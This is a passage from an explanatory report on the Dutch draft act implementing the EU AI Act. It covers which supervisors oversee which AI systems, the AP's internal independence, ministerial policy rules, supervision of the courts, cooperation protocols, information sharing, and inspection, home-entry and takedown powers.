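The credit score shows why the objection has some force. The high-risk rules require, among other things, that a provider check the data for bias and that people can understand the system's output. These requirements mainly protect the applicant, but at a bank the draft would leave them to the supervisor whose main task is financial soundness. The AFM could still act under financial law, and in May 2026 it published five expectations of how financial firms should counter discrimination. However, it could not enforce the AI Act's requirements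 for the bank's model.

The AFM also notes that when a bank breaks a transparency rule or a prohibition, the root cause may lie in an AI system that DNB supervises. For example, if a faulty credit model led a bank's chatbot to mislead customers about how much they could borrow, the AFM could deal with the misleading answers but would need DNB to deal with the model.

The AFM's alternative would still require coordination. The two supervisors would have to agree about the same model at the same bank, whereas under the draft they apply the same rule to different firms. The bank might also have to answer to both, which dividing supervision by licence avoids. The NVB asked for clearer roles and low supervision costs, and a second supervisor for each credit model would make both harder. A compromise would be to let DNB lead at banks but require it to involve the AFM where customers' interests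 are at stake.

Article 74(6) of the AI Act does not specify whether conduct or prudential supervisors should be responsible, so either division would comply with EU law.

### DNB's position and the minister's reply

DNB does not appear to have published a response to the draft. Its clearest statement predates the draft and is in a report it published with the AFM in April 2024. *De impact van AI op de financiële sector en het toezicht* described the two existing supervisors as the enforcers of the AI Act where firms use AI for financial services, but did not address how to divide the work between them. The report also called for broad cooperation between supervisors because of the particular risks to fundamental rights.

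The AP and the RDI took the same position in their joint advice of November 2024. They recommended the AP, DNB and the AFM as new market surveillance authorities for the Annex III fields and the prohibited practices. This gives the AFM some support, since the advice gave both financial supervisors a role in both subjects, but it did not say that both should examine the same firm. DNB should also have carried out an implementation test, because the April letter announced one for every intended authority.

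Heinen, who asked the AFM for its test on 28 April, does not appear to have answered the objection in public by December 2026.

### Nearly 7,000 firms and four posts

The AFM considers its tasks under the draft workable on certain conditions, including more staff and a cooperation agreement with DNB. It based this judgment on the draft's division of tasks. The AFM also wants a role in supervising high-risk systems at banks, and if the government agreed, it would need more staff than the test assumes.

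About 6,600 firms have an AFM licence. About 6,300 are advisers and intermediaries, about 190 are investment firms and funds, 85 provide consumer credit and 60 provide mortgages. The AFM would also supervise about 340 banks, insurers and pension funds with a DNB licence, but only on transparency and some of the prohibitions. Its budget framework for 2025 to 2028 includes four full-time posts to supervise both groups, or roughly one for every 1,700 firms.

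The task is smaller than that ratio suggests. Only the 145 or so lenders are likely to use their own credit scores, and the AFM does not yet know how many of the other firms use AI that the Act covers. Even so, after a first exploration and a few in-depth studies, it concluded that four posts were too few, but it has not said how many it needs. It plans to find the extra capacity within the current framework, evaluate the costs in the third quarter of 2027 and include the result in the framework that starts in 2029.

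Part of the cost comes from work the AFM has not done before. It would have to examine AI systems themselves, approve some test plans in advance and set up a reporting point for serious incidents. It could not estimate the IT costs of the reporting point. For credit models, it says it can use hardly any of its existing product supervision. The AFM's mandate fits the Act well, but the AFM still has to acquire much of the expertise. The AFM's *Trend Monitor 2027* (2026), published on 10 November, names the responsible use of AI as a focus of its new strategy for 2027 to 2030.

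Financial firms pay for their supervision through levies, so the NVB asked whether the benefits of keeping sector supervisors outweigh a possible rise in costs.

### Secrecy and Article 8.8

The AFM and DNB work under the Financial Supervision Act (Wet op het financieel toezicht, Wft), which has stricter secrecy rules than most Dutch authorities follow. The draft's explanatory memorandum relies on the general duty of confidentiality in administrative law to protect information that supervisors obtain under the AI Act. The AFM wants the Wft rules to apply in the financial sector instead, arguing that it can gather information properly only if confidentiality is secure.

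Banks have their own reason to want strict secrecy. The NVB warned that criminals could adapt their behaviour if details of systems for detecting money laundering became public.

Article 8.8 of the draft adds Article 1:93i to the Wft, under which the AFM and DNB may use confidential information from their financial supervision for their work on the AI Act. They may also share it with the AP if this helps them or the AP carry out their tasks under the implementing law. EU secrecy rules that cover the information still apply.

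If DNB learned during an ordinary inspection that a bank's credit model relied on poor data, Article 8.8 would let it use that knowledge to enforce the AI Act. The AFM also wants to use information gathered under the AI Act to enforce the Wft, but Article 8.8 does not provide for that. An example would be documents from an AI Act examination showing that a lender's chatbot recommended loans people could not afford.

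The AFM also asks for permission to share AI Act information, under conditions, with supervisors elsewhere in Europe and beyond. The draft's general rules on data sharing concern Dutch authorities, but a lender may use the same model in several countries. The AFM wants to keep what firms hand over during supervision secret, but it also wants the power to publish warnings and sanctions, which the draft does not provide.

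## How the draft protects independence

Independence has more than one meaning in AI supervision. A supervisor is independent of ministers if no minister can tell it which cases to pursue or how to decide them. It is independent of the parties it supervises if it has no stake in the outcome, which is harder to ensure when it supervises a ministry than when it supervises a software company. Tasks inside one authority can also be independent of each other, so that the staff who enforce privacy law do not decide how their colleagues enforce the AI Act. A supervisor can have one form of independence without the others. For example, the president of a court is independent of ministers but is part of the court.

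### Two standards in the AI Act

Under the general standard in Article 70 of the AI Act, national authorities must exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and their members must avoid anything incompatible with their duties. A member state does not have to place the authority outside the government. The EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation sets nearly the same requirement for product inspectorates, many of which belong to ministries.

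Article 74(8) sets stricter rules for high-risk systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control, the administration of justice and democratic processes, including biometric systems for these purposes. For these systems, a member state must choose its data protection authority or another body that meets the conditions in the EU directive on data protection in police work. Such a body acts with complete independence and takes no instructions. The government can dismiss its members only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the office. Article 74(8) also forbids supervision that affects the independence of the courts or interferes with their judicial work.

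The draft meets the stricter standard for police, migration and elections simply by choosing the AP as the supervisor. It gives the courts their own supervisors.

### The separation inside the AP

In the April letter to the Tweede Kamer, Aerdts announced that AI supervision within the AP would be independent of privacy supervision and equal to it. Article 6.1 of the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie* implements this by requiring the AP to make one board member, who may not be the chair, responsible for its tasks under the act. A decision on those tasks counts only if that member has voted for it. The AP must also keep the staff who carry out these tasks apart from its other staff, except for services that support the whole organisation.

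The AI member can veto a decision but cannot make one alone. Suppose the AP's board has three members and decides by majority. If the AI member wants to fine a company for a manipulative chatbot, at least one colleague must agree. If both colleagues want the fine but the AI member objects, the company is not fined.

The rule also creates a practical risk, because Article 6.1 names no deputy for the AI member. On a strict reading, the AP could take no AI decisions while that member was ill or the post was vacant. The AP would have to arrange a replacement in its board regulations. Ministers normally approve such regulations for bodies like the AP, but Article 6.1 waives their approval for the rules on the AI member. The article also leaves open who is eligible for the post. The draft excludes only the chair, although rules in the Staatscourant (2025) distinguish the AP's ordinary members from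 extraordinary members, whom the AP itself appoints.

Under the separation, the AP's privacy staff and the AI staff would examine different questions in a case that falls under both laws. For example, a university might use software that watches students through their webcams during online exams and flags suspected cheating. One student complains that it keeps flagging her because it works badly in poor light. The AP's privacy staff would ask whether the university may film students at home and how long it keeps the recordings. Once the high-risk rules apply, the AI staff would ask whether the developer tested the software on suitable data and whether a lecturer can check and overrule its warnings.

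If the filming breaks the GDPR, the board can prohibit it even if the AI member objects, because the prohibition is not a decision under the implementing act. The university must then stop filming, even if the software complies with the AI Act. If the filming is lawful but the software is unreliable, the board can intervene under the AI Act only with the AI member's vote. The student could therefore receive two decisions from the AP with different outcomes. They would not contradict each other legally, but the AP would have to explain them well.

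The AI Act also concerns product safety and innovation, and a separate member makes it less likely that the AP will treat every AI case as a privacy case. Article 6.1 accordingly extends the task of the AP's advisory council to trustworthy AI, including support for innovation. The separation also helps keep ministerial policy rules for AI supervision from affecting privacy supervision, for which EU law requires complete independence.

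Separating the staff makes it harder to use the AP's experience with the GDPR, which was one reason Aerdts chose the AP. Chapter 5 of the draft regulates the exchange of information between authorities but not between the two sides of the AP. CDA members asked in the Tweede Kamer how the separate and equal position would work in practice.

The AP's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, welcomed the draft as a whole rather than Article 6.1 in particular. According to Security Management's *EU AI Act Nederlandse toezichthouders AP en RDI krijgen sleutelrol*, he noted that the cabinet had adopted almost all of the advice from the AP and the RDI. The April letter also announced formal legislative advice from the AP, but the AP does not appear to have published it.

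### Policy rules from a minister

A policy rule (*beleidsregel*) is a general rule on how an authority should use its powers. The Dutch act implementing the GDPR prevents ministers from setting such rules for the AP. Article 6.2 of the draft makes an exception for AI. The Minister of Economic Affairs may set policy rules on how the AP applies chapters 4 and 5, which cover the regulatory sandbox, tests in real-world conditions, cooperation, data sharing and coordination. The minister must first consult the Minister of Justice and Security but does not need that minister's consent.

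This power does not cover investigations and fines, which are in chapter 3. For example, the minister could ask the AP to give small companies priority in the sandbox, but could not tell it to fine them less.

The boundary is less clear in chapter 5, which requires the authorities to agree, as far as possible, on a uniform interpretation of the AI Act's terms. A policy rule from the minister about that requirement could influence what the AP regards as high-risk. The government probably intends such rules to cover practical arrangements, and it could prevent the problem by excluding questions of interpretation from the minister's power.

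Article 6.2 weakens the AP's independence in two more ways. It sets aside two provisions of the Dutch GDPR act that limit a minister's usual powers over the AP, and it lets the Minister of Economic Affairs make rules about the information the AP must supply.

None of this applies to the high-risk systems in Article 74(8) of the AI Act. For example, if a company wanted to use the sandbox for a system that helps the police assess the reliability of evidence, the minister's policy rules would not bind the AP. Without this exception, the draft would be hard to reconcile with the requirement that the supervisor take no instructions.

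The exception does not cover prohibited practices. If the AP investigated whether a police force had used a banned form of crime prediction, the minister's rules on cooperation could still apply. This follows the AI Act, which also limits its stricter standard to high-risk systems, but investigating the police is just as sensitive when the practice is prohibited.

Article 6.3 gives the Minister of Finance a similar power regarding the AFM and DNB, again only for chapters 4 and 5. The Minister of Finance needs the agreement of the Minister of Economic Affairs, whereas for the AP, the ministers only need to consult each other.

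### An inspectorate inside a ministry

The RDI and the ILT have no comparable position, because their inspectors act in a minister's name. Whether this complies with the AI Act depends on how much independence Article 70 requires.

The AI Act's wording favours the government, because it requires complete independence in only a few sensitive fields and uses milder terms for the rest. This suggests that the EU legislators accepted ministerial inspectorates in the other fields. Companies can challenge a fine in court, and government-wide directions restrict a Dutch minister's ability to stop an inspectorate's investigation or steer its findings.

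But the cabinet can change those directions without parliament, and the draft itself does not ban instructions in individual cases. The Minister of Economic Affairs is also responsible for promoting Dutch industry. If the RDI found a serious fault in software from a company the ministry was trying to attract, the minister would have both an interest in the outcome and the legal power to decide on the fine.

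The problem is greater when the state uses the system itself. Rijkswaterstaat, the agency that runs the national motorways and many tunnels and locks, is part of the Ministry of Infrastructure. If it used AI to close tunnel lanes after an accident, the likely supervisor would be the ILT, which belongs to the same ministry. The Minister of Infrastructure would then be responsible for both the tunnel and the supervision of its software. A fine would go from the ministry's budget to the state's own treasury.

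The AP is in a stronger position to act against the state than an inspector who acts on behalf of a minister, because such an inspector could hardly fine that minister. In December 2021 the AP fined the Minister of Finance €2.75 million because the tax administration had unlawfully used data on the nationality of people applying for childcare benefits.

The arrangement for the inspectorates is probably lawful, since Article 70 concerns how an authority exercises its powers more than where it sits in the government. But it is weak for systems the state itself runs. Parliament could write a ban on individual instructions into the act, or require an inspectorate from another ministry to supervise state infrastructure. The weakness affects only part of the supervisory system, because the AP supervises AI at the police, the immigration service and municipal benefits offices.

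### Supervisors for the courts

AI that helps judges research facts and law, or apply the law to a case, is high-risk under point 8(a) of Annex III. The procurator general at the Supreme Court would supervise these systems in the district courts, the courts of appeal, the Supreme Court, two specialised appeal tribunals and the procurator general's own office. That office advises the Supreme Court on its cases and is separate from the Public Prosecution Service. The chair of the Council of State's judicial division would supervise that division's systems.

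Article 2.5 removes most of the usual powers. The two officers cannot appoint inspectors under the act, impose fines, order a court to stop using a system or take part in joint investigations with the European Commission. These limits protect judges, because an order to switch off a research tool during a trial could affect the case. The officers keep the right under the AI Act to see the documentation that a system's provider must draw up.

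The Council for the Judiciary (Raad voor de rechtspraak), which represents the courts, examined these provisions in its *Advies conceptwetsvoorstel uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* of 15 July 2026. It had no serious objections to the bill but asked for clarification on many points, including how supervision without the usual powers could meet the AI Act's requirement of effective and dissuasive enforcement, especially of the prohibitions.

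In its advice, the Raad voor de rechtspraak also questions how supervision of the courts is divided between the procurator general and the AP. It says the explanatory memorandum gives the impression that the procurator general supervises only high-risk systems and the AP supervises everything else. The Raad wants the procurator general to supervise all AI that can influence judicial work, including compliance with the prohibitions, the transparency duties and the AI literacy duty.

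Article 2.2 supports the reading that worries the Raad, because it assigns those other subjects to the AP without an exception for courts. Oddly, the AP could then fine a court for failing to disclose that a chatbot it had built for litigants was a machine, but the procurator general could not fine a court for using a defective system to help decide cases. The Raad asked for a clearer explanatory memorandum, but the change it wants would require amending Article 2.2.

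The Raad also wants Article 2.5 to exempt the procurator general from running the joint sandbox, because that role could damage judicial independence or create an appearance of bias.

The Raad also asked what happens if the judiciary adapts an existing general-purpose model and builds its own system on it. The judiciary could then become the provider of both the model and the system. This could bring a tool that is not high-risk, such as one that transcribes hearings, under the AI Office's exclusive competence.

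Article 2.2 has another gap that the advice does not mention. Point 8(a) also covers similar AI in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The draft assigns supervision only for the systems of the courts it lists, and gives the AP only point 8(b), on democratic processes. An arbitration institute that used AI to weigh evidence would therefore seem to have no supervisor for the high-risk rules.

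The Dutch Bar Association (NOvA) objected that the draft creates separate supervision for the courts but not for lawyers. It wants to work out with the government how to coordinate supervision and protect the profession's special position. The concern is understandable, since an inspector examining a law firm's AI system may come across confidential client files. However, the firm's supervisor would usually be the AP, which is at least independent of the ministers that lawyers litigate against.

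### A complaint against a court

Article 85 of the AI Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach. Article 8.7 of the draft amends the Judiciary Organisation Act to add a procedure for the courts.

Suppose a tenant loses an eviction case after the high-risk rules have taken effect, then learns that the district court used AI to summarise the file and search case law. If the tenant suspects that nobody competent was overseeing the system, they can write to the procurator general, giving their name and address and a clear description of the suspected breach. The complaint may concern how the court used the system but not the content of the judgment. To challenge the eviction itself, the tenant has to appeal.

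The procurator general lets the tenant and the court's board provide information, and tells both the outcome of this preliminary inquiry. The procurator general may drop the complaint if it is clearly unfounded, incomplete or far too late, if the tenant has too little stake in an investigation, or if someone else has already raised the same breach. Otherwise the procurator general must ask the Supreme Court to investigate, and can also do so without a complaint.

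The Supreme Court can hear witnesses and consult experts. It may base its judgment only on information that both the tenant and the court's board have had a proper chance to respond to. It then decides whether the district court broke the AI Act and gives its reasons in writing. Under this procedure, the Supreme Court cannot impose a fine, ban the system or reopen the eviction case. The tenant could use a favourable decision in an appeal, if there was still time for one.

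The complaint route is wider than the procurator general's task under Article 2.2 because it covers any breach of the AI Act by a court acting in its "judicial capacity". A complaint about a prohibited practice could therefore reach the Supreme Court even though the AP is the designated supervisor.

It is unclear what "judicial capacity" covers. The Raad voor de rechtspraak pointed out that the AI Act uses the term to keep supervisors away from judicial work, whereas the draft law uses it to define what people can complain about. Its example is software that assigns cases to judges by expertise, workload or leave. The Commission's draft guidelines do not treat such software as high-risk, but it affects which judge hears a case, so a litigant could argue that it belongs to the court's judicial work. The Raad also wants a clearer explanation of when someone should complain and when they should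 appeal.

If the complaint is about the Supreme Court, the procedure is almost the same. The president of the Supreme Court takes the place of the court's board and gives the procurator general general information. The Supreme Court itself then decides whether it has broken the AI Act. If the complaint is about the procurator general's office, the procurator general first decides whether to pass it on, and the Supreme Court makes the final judgment.

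This keeps the government out of the supervision, but the supervisor is still closely tied to the institution under investigation. No higher Dutch court exists to take such a case, but the draft could have required judges from other courts to hear complaints about the Supreme Court, or a substitute to handle complaints about the procurator general's office.

The Council of State has no comparable procedure. Articles 8.1 and 8.4 extend the complaint route to the two specialised tribunals, but the draft does not amend the Council of State Act. Someone could still complain to the chair of the judicial division about AI in that division under Article 85 of the AI Act. The chair would then have to devise a procedure and investigate their own division, and the draft provides no way to take the complaint from there to the Supreme Court.

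## How the authorities must work together

The draft law requires two bodies to coordinate AI supervision but gives them no authority over the supervisors they coordinate. Article 5.4 of the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie* assigns this task jointly to the AP and the Minister of Economic Affairs, on whose behalf the RDI would do the work. They must coordinate supervision and enforcement nationally, contribute to consistent application of the AI Act across the EU, and help the market surveillance authorities develop expertise and infrastructure.

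Under their last task, the coordinators may build up knowledge or technical facilities and make them available to the other authorities. The ILT, which will probably see few cableways with AI, could borrow a specialist from the RDI to test one instead of hiring its own. The coordinators could also build one reporting point for serious incidents, so that the AFM and others need not each set up their own. Article 5.4 permits this help but does not require it, so the ILT could not insist on it. The article also lets the minister make further rules about sharing expertise and infrastructure, but not about coordination itself.

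### What the coordinators cannot do

Neither coordinator can instruct another authority under Article 5.4, take over its case or settle a dispute about which authority is competent. Members of the D66 party asked in the Tweede Kamer whether the AP and the RDI could draw up joint enforcement frameworks, guidelines on interpretation or supervision agendas. The draft does not prevent this, but it does not oblige the other authorities to follow such documents. JA21 members asked how the two could enforce coordination and how supervisors would resolve disputes over overlapping responsibilities. The draft has no procedure for either.

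The ministers' policy rules come closest to a binding instrument. Ministers could use them to set out how the AP, the AFM and DNB handle overlapping cases. The inspectorates already answer to ministers, so the cabinet could in theory extend one rule to all the authorities except the courts' supervisors and, in fields such as policing, the AP. But a policy rule cannot decide a particular dispute.

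The two coordinators are unequal because the Minister of Economic Affairs can set policy rules for the AP's part of the coordination, while the AP has no such power over the minister.

In their first advice, of November 2023, the supervisors RDI and AP proposed a light, facilitating form of coordination, with the competent market surveillance authority in the lead whenever it uses its powers. This restraint also has a legal reason. If the minister, as coordinator, could overrule the AP in a case about police software, the AP would no longer meet the AI Act's requirement that it take no instructions in that field.

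### The compulsory protocol

Article 5.1 requires all national competent authorities (the market surveillance authorities and the notifying authorities) to make agreements with each other and publish them in the *Staatscourant* as a cooperation protocol. The protocol must at least cover how to interpret the AI Act's terms as uniformly as possible.

The authorities need a common interpretation of "safety component". The RDI would apply the term to software in power grids, the ILT to roads and the NLA to lifts. Without a common interpretation, the same fault-detection program could be classed as high-risk in a power grid but not in a road tunnel.

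The draft sets no deadline for the authorities to agree on the protocol and no consequence if they fail to. They can use the protocol to settle who leads when two of them are competent and how quickly they must answer each other, but the draft does not require them to do so. Their shared interpretation of the AI Act would not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over what the Act means.

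The duty also covers the procurator general at the Supreme Court and the chair of the Council of State's judicial division, because their exemptions in Article 2.5 do not extend to the chapter on cooperation. Read literally, the draft law would require them to agree with ministers on how to interpret the Act, even though the procurator general may later have to bring a complaint about a court's AI before the Supreme Court. An exemption or a separate arrangement for the courts would suit their position better.

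The draft does not designate the NVWA and the NLA for toys and lifts, so they have no clear duty to join the protocol for those products unless other rules require it.

The draft law covers coordination with the rest of Europe in less detail. The NVB objected that the proposal contains little about cooperation with the AI Office, the European Central Bank and the European bodies for banking and data protection. A uniform Dutch interpretation of the rules is of little use to a Dutch bank that operates in Germany if the German supervisor interprets them differently. Article 5.4 makes European consistency one of the coordinators' tasks but lets them decide how to achieve it.

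### What the supervisors have done together so far

The authorities can build on existing cooperation. In 2021 the AP, the AFM, the consumer authority ACM and the media authority set up a platform for digital supervisors, the Samenwerkingsplatform Digitale Toezichthouders. The RDI chairs a working group of supervisors on AI, and the AP has a directorate that coordinates the supervision of algorithms.

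The working group held several workshops to prepare for the 2023 advice. Twenty other supervisors then helped the AP and the RDI with the final advice of November 2024, according to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine. In it, the RDI and the AP urged supervisors to start preparing, separately and together, while the government wrote the law, because the AI Act's deadlines were already running. Banks also meet the AFM, DNB and the AP at round tables on AI, which the NVB considers valuable.

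The main result has been the advice on who should supervise what. The authorities have been slower to agree on how to apply the Act. In June 2026 the AFM wrote that the supervisors still had to work out how to cooperate, and that its own preparations depended partly on how intensively the AP and the RDI worked on this. Besides its agreement with DNB, the AFM expects to need one with the AP, the RDI and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

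### Who may pass information to whom

Dutch authorities are not free to share whatever they learn about a company or a citizen, so the draft creates several legal ways to share this information. The table leaves out the separate provision for the financial supervisors.

| From | To | Condition | Provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A national competent authority | Another national competent authority | The sender obtained the information in its AI Act work, and an AI Act task requires sharing it | Art. 5.1(2) |
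| A market surveillance authority | A criminal investigation body or another supervisor | The recipient needs it for a statutory task connected with AI systems | Art. 5.2(1) and (2) |
| Another supervisor | A market surveillance authority | The information concerns AI systems, and the recipient needs it for an AI Act task | Art. 5.2(3) and (4) |
| A fundamental rights authority | Another fundamental rights authority | The exchange is necessary for their task or a legal duty; it may include personal data | Art. 5.3(2) |

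All four routes are optional for the sender. The two under Article 5.2 also require a ministerial regulation that names both the sender and the recipient, so no authority can use them until a minister adopts that regulation.

For example, the AP might investigate an app that generates sexual images of children, which is both a breach of the AI Act and a criminal matter. If the regulation names the AP and a criminal investigation service, the AP may give the service evidence it needs. The provision for sharing information with the AP covers only supervisors, so the service would need a basis in other law to give the AP any further evidence about the app that it found on a suspect's computer.

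### The single point of contact

A toymaker unsure whether the NVWA or the RDI supervises its talking doll could ask the single point of contact, which the RDI would run.

The toymaker can expect the contact point to direct it to an authority, but the draft does not let the contact point decide which authority is competent, and its answer would not bind the NVWA. The draft also sets no deadline for replying. ICTRecht therefore warned companies not to expect a one-stop shop. After asking the contact point, the toymaker would still deal separately with every authority that supervises the doll.

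A citizen who wants to complain that an AI system breaks the Act must go to a market surveillance authority. Under general Dutch administrative law, an administrative body that receives a letter for which another body is clearly competent must forward it without delay and tell the sender. If a student wrote to the RDI by mistake about exam software, the RDI would have to forward the complaint to the AP, the only authority that could be competent for the high-risk rules in that case. The duty helps less with systems on the boundary between two authorities' areas, where it may be unclear who is competent.

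### The fundamental rights authorities

The April letter to the Tweede Kamer lists six fundamental rights authorities:

- the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights
- the AP, as privacy supervisor
- the procurator general at the Supreme Court
- the chair of the Council of State's judicial division
- the board of the Central Appeals Tribunal (Centrale Raad van Beroep)
- the board of the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal (College van Beroep voor het bedrijfsleven)

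The Raad voor de rechtspraak (2026) describes the Institute as the authority for fundamental rights in the broad sense. The others have narrower remits.

The AI Act does not list the EU laws that make a body a fundamental rights authority. The Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering explained that the ministries of the Interior and Justice therefore drew up the Dutch list of these authorities in consultation with the bodies concerned. The list was due by 2 November 2024, but the Commission allowed a few extra weeks. Article 2.4 makes the Minister of the Interior responsible for the list.

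These authorities cannot impose fines under the AI Act, but they can make a reasoned request for a technical test of a high-risk system if the documentation they obtain through a market surveillance authority does not show whether a violation has occurred. The market surveillance authority must then organise the test within a reasonable time and closely involve the authority that requested it.

A market surveillance authority must also notify the authorities that protect fundamental rights when a provider reports a serious incident involving a breach of those rights. It must inform them and cooperate with them if it finds risks to fundamental rights while evaluating a system. It must consult them before acting against a high-risk system that meets the Act's requirements but still endangers people's rights.

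Article 5.3 requires the fundamental rights authorities to record their working arrangements for these tasks in one or more published protocols where this is needed to carry out the tasks efficiently and effectively. The Institute has already published a practical guide for supervisors and policymakers, *Overzicht van grondrechtenbescherming in de AI-verordening* (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2025), which treats AI supervision as a form of fundamental rights protection.

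The AP's role is the hardest to follow because the AP is a fundamental rights authority, a market surveillance authority and a coordinator, and also supervises compliance with the GDPR. The NVB complained that banks cannot always tell which role the AP is acting in. A protocol could require the AP to state its role and legal basis in every request for information.

### A hospital with one program and two uses

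Suppose that in 2029, when all the high-risk rules apply, a hospital buys a program that ranks patients in the emergency department by urgency and also draws up the nurses' rosters.

The AP supervises the ranking function because it is emergency triage, and the IGJ also supervises it if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Using the same function to rank the hospital's patients for planned knee operations would probably not be emergency triage, so the IGJ might then be the only supervisor for the high-risk rules. If the function were not a medical device either, those rules might not apply at all.

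Rostering software is high-risk only in some forms. A function that matches nurses' availability to open shifts generally falls outside point 4 of Annex III. But one that assigns night shifts to the nurses it predicts are least likely to call in sick allocates work based on individual behaviour or traits, so it is high-risk and the AP is the competent authority. The NLA supervises working hours but has no role under the AI Act here.

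Article 5.1 lets the AP and the IGJ share what they find in their AI Act investigations, as long as an AI Act task requires it. If the AP discovered that the rosters left nurses too little rest, it could not use Article 5.1 to pass this to the NLA for its work on working hours, even if the NLA is a national competent authority for lifts. The AP would need Article 5.2 and a regulation naming both authorities. The IGJ would need the same to tell the AP that an inspector on an ordinary visit had noticed doctors constantly overruling the ranking.

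If a nurse complained to the Institute that the program gave older staff worse shifts, the Institute could ask the AP for the provider's documentation and, if that was inconclusive, for a test of the program. The Institute would then give a non-binding opinion on whether the hospital had discriminated. The AP would decide for itself whether the program complied with the AI Act.

The AP and the IGJ might also reach different conclusions about whether the ranking function is high-risk, but often their findings would be compatible. For example, the IGJ could find that the function is not a medical device requiring outside assessment, and the AP could find that it is emergency triage. If both are right, the function is high-risk, because one ground is enough.

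The authorities would come into conflict if the provider argued that the ranking followed fixed rules written by doctors and was therefore not an AI system, and the IGJ accepted this but the AP did not. The IGJ would then drop its AI Act investigation while the AP ordered the provider to meet the high-risk requirements. The protocol should give them a common definition to start from, but they might still apply it differently. As a party to the dispute, the AP could hardly mediate as coordinator. The RDI could still mediate, but it could only propose a solution, not impose one.

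The provider could object to the AP's order and then go to court. The judge would decide whether the order was lawful and could ask the Court of Justice how to interpret the definition. The process could take years. The draft could shorten it by naming a lead authority for such cases, or by requiring both authorities to seek the coordinators' opinion before either decides. Under the current draft, the hospital would do best to follow the stricter reading, because the IGJ's view would not bind the AP.

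## Investigation powers and fines

Chapter 3 of the draft sets out the powers to investigate and punish. Many come from the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which specifies what product inspectors must be able to do. Others come from the AI Act or from the General Administrative Law Act (Algemene wet bestuursrecht, Awb), which covers all Dutch supervisors. The authorities can use these powers under the AI Act only once the law is in force, and the two supervisors of the courts do not get them.

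An example can show how the powers work together. A developer runs a small company from a flat in Utrecht. Its website uses another firm's image model to turn photographs of clothed people into realistic nude images without their consent. The AI Act has banned marketing a system for this purpose since 2 December 2026, and the AP would supervise compliance.

### Inspectors and test purchases

The AP first has to appoint its inspectors. Article 3.1 of the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie* refers to "persons" rather than officials, which suits the AFM and DNB, whose staff are not civil servants.

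Under the Dutch General Administrative Law Act (Awb), inspectors may demand information, copy records and enter business premises, as far as their task reasonably requires. The company must cooperate. For high-risk systems, the AI Act also gives authorities access to the provider's documentation and training data. An authority can demand the source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the requirements, and only after tests and audits have proved insufficient.

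People with a professional duty of secrecy may refuse to cooperate as far as that duty extends. The bar association, the NOvA, warned that lawyers may have to invoke this exception against the AP, which could make supervision of their AI ineffective. It pointed to the consumer authority ACM, which uses independent officers to protect privileged correspondence. The AP could adopt a similar procedure without a change to the draft.

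The AP will probably want to test the Utrecht website before the developer learns of the investigation. Article 3.3 lets an inspector open an account under a false name if the task requires it, and upload a photograph of a colleague who has agreed to this. The inspector does not have to show identification on request, although supervisors normally must.

Inspectors don't need a judge's approval to give false details when they use an AI system. The safeguard is a written report that explains why the deception was necessary, what false details the inspector gave, when and where they used the system, and what they found. Inspectors may identify themselves in the report by number instead of by name.

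### Entering a home

Dutch supervisors normally need the occupant's consent to enter a home, such as a flat where a developer keeps company records. Article 3.2 lets AI inspectors enter without consent to demand documents, carry out an inspection or gather evidence, and they may bring equipment.

An investigating judge (*rechter-commissaris*), who mainly authorises far-reaching steps in criminal investigations, must approve entry beforehand. The request must explain why entry is proportionate and why a milder method would not work. The judge may hear the public prosecution service before deciding.

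If the judge refuses a warrant, Article 3.2 lets the Minister of Economic Affairs appeal, but not the authority that requested it. The AP would depend on a minister to contest a refusal in its own investigation. This looks like a drafting error, because the comparable provision on online content lets the market surveillance authority appeal. It is worth correcting, especially for investigations of police or migration systems, in which the AP must not take instructions.

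The power is not new in Dutch law. In 2022 the government proposed similar powers for inspectors under several product laws. The Council of State (Staatscourant, 2022) recommended adding a general provision on the new powers to the Awb within the foreseeable future. It also asked whether a mayor was well placed to authorise entry into homes, as that bill proposed. The government gave the decision to the investigating judge instead. The AI draft does the same, but it still regulates the powers separately rather than in the Awb.

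The Raad voor de rechtspraak questions whether AI supervision justifies entering homes. It notes that in criminal cases an investigating judge can authorise this only under strict conditions, such as suspicion of a serious offence. The explanatory memorandum compares the power with one in the Telecommunications Act and considers it compatible with Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the home. The Raad replies that the Telecommunications Act protects interests of a different order, and asks the government to explain why the intrusion is necessary here.

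The power is easier to justify as necessary in the Utrecht case, where the system can seriously harm people and the flat is the company's only premises. It is much harder to justify for missing paperwork on a program that ranks job applicants, yet Article 3.2 covers both. The judge would have to decide in each case whether using the power is necessary. Parliament could help by limiting it to serious breaches.

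### Stopping the system and removing it from the internet

If the AP establishes a breach, Article 3.5 lets it require the developer to end the breach. If the developer fails to do so, the AP can prohibit the system or order its withdrawal from the market without a judge's approval. EU law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority imposes a measure, but the authority can skip this step in urgent cases. If a system poses a risk and breaks the Act, the deadline for correcting it may not exceed 15 working days.

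The same article covers three less obvious situations:

- a provider has wrongly classified its system as not high-risk
- a high-risk system meets every requirement but still endangers people
- a provider has neglected a formality, such as the CE marking

If the developer ignores the AP and leaves the website online, Article 3.4 allows the AP to order someone else who can act, such as the hosting company, to remove content, restrict access to the website or display a warning to visitors. If that company does not comply in time, the AP can order a provider of online services to take reasonable steps to restrict access.

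The draft includes several safeguards on this power because it affects companies that may have done nothing wrong. The system must pose a serious risk, and the authority must have no other effective means of removing that risk. An investigating judge must approve the order in advance, based on a reasoned request, and the authority must disclose the judge's permission with the order.

An order may never lead to internet traffic being blocked or filtered. The AP could ask a Dutch host to take the Utrecht website down, but it could not make internet providers block the address for their customers. If the developer moved the site to a host outside the EU that ignored Dutch orders, people in the Netherlands could probably still reach it. The limit protects freedom of information but makes orders somewhat less effective against the providers that are hardest to find.

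### Enforcement orders

Article 3.6 lets an authority enforce its demands through an order under administrative coercion (*last onder bestuursdwang*). The order sets a deadline, and if the offender misses it, the authority may take the necessary action itself and charge the offender for it. Under the Awb, an authority with this power may instead set a penalty payment, which the offender owes for each day or each breach after the deadline.

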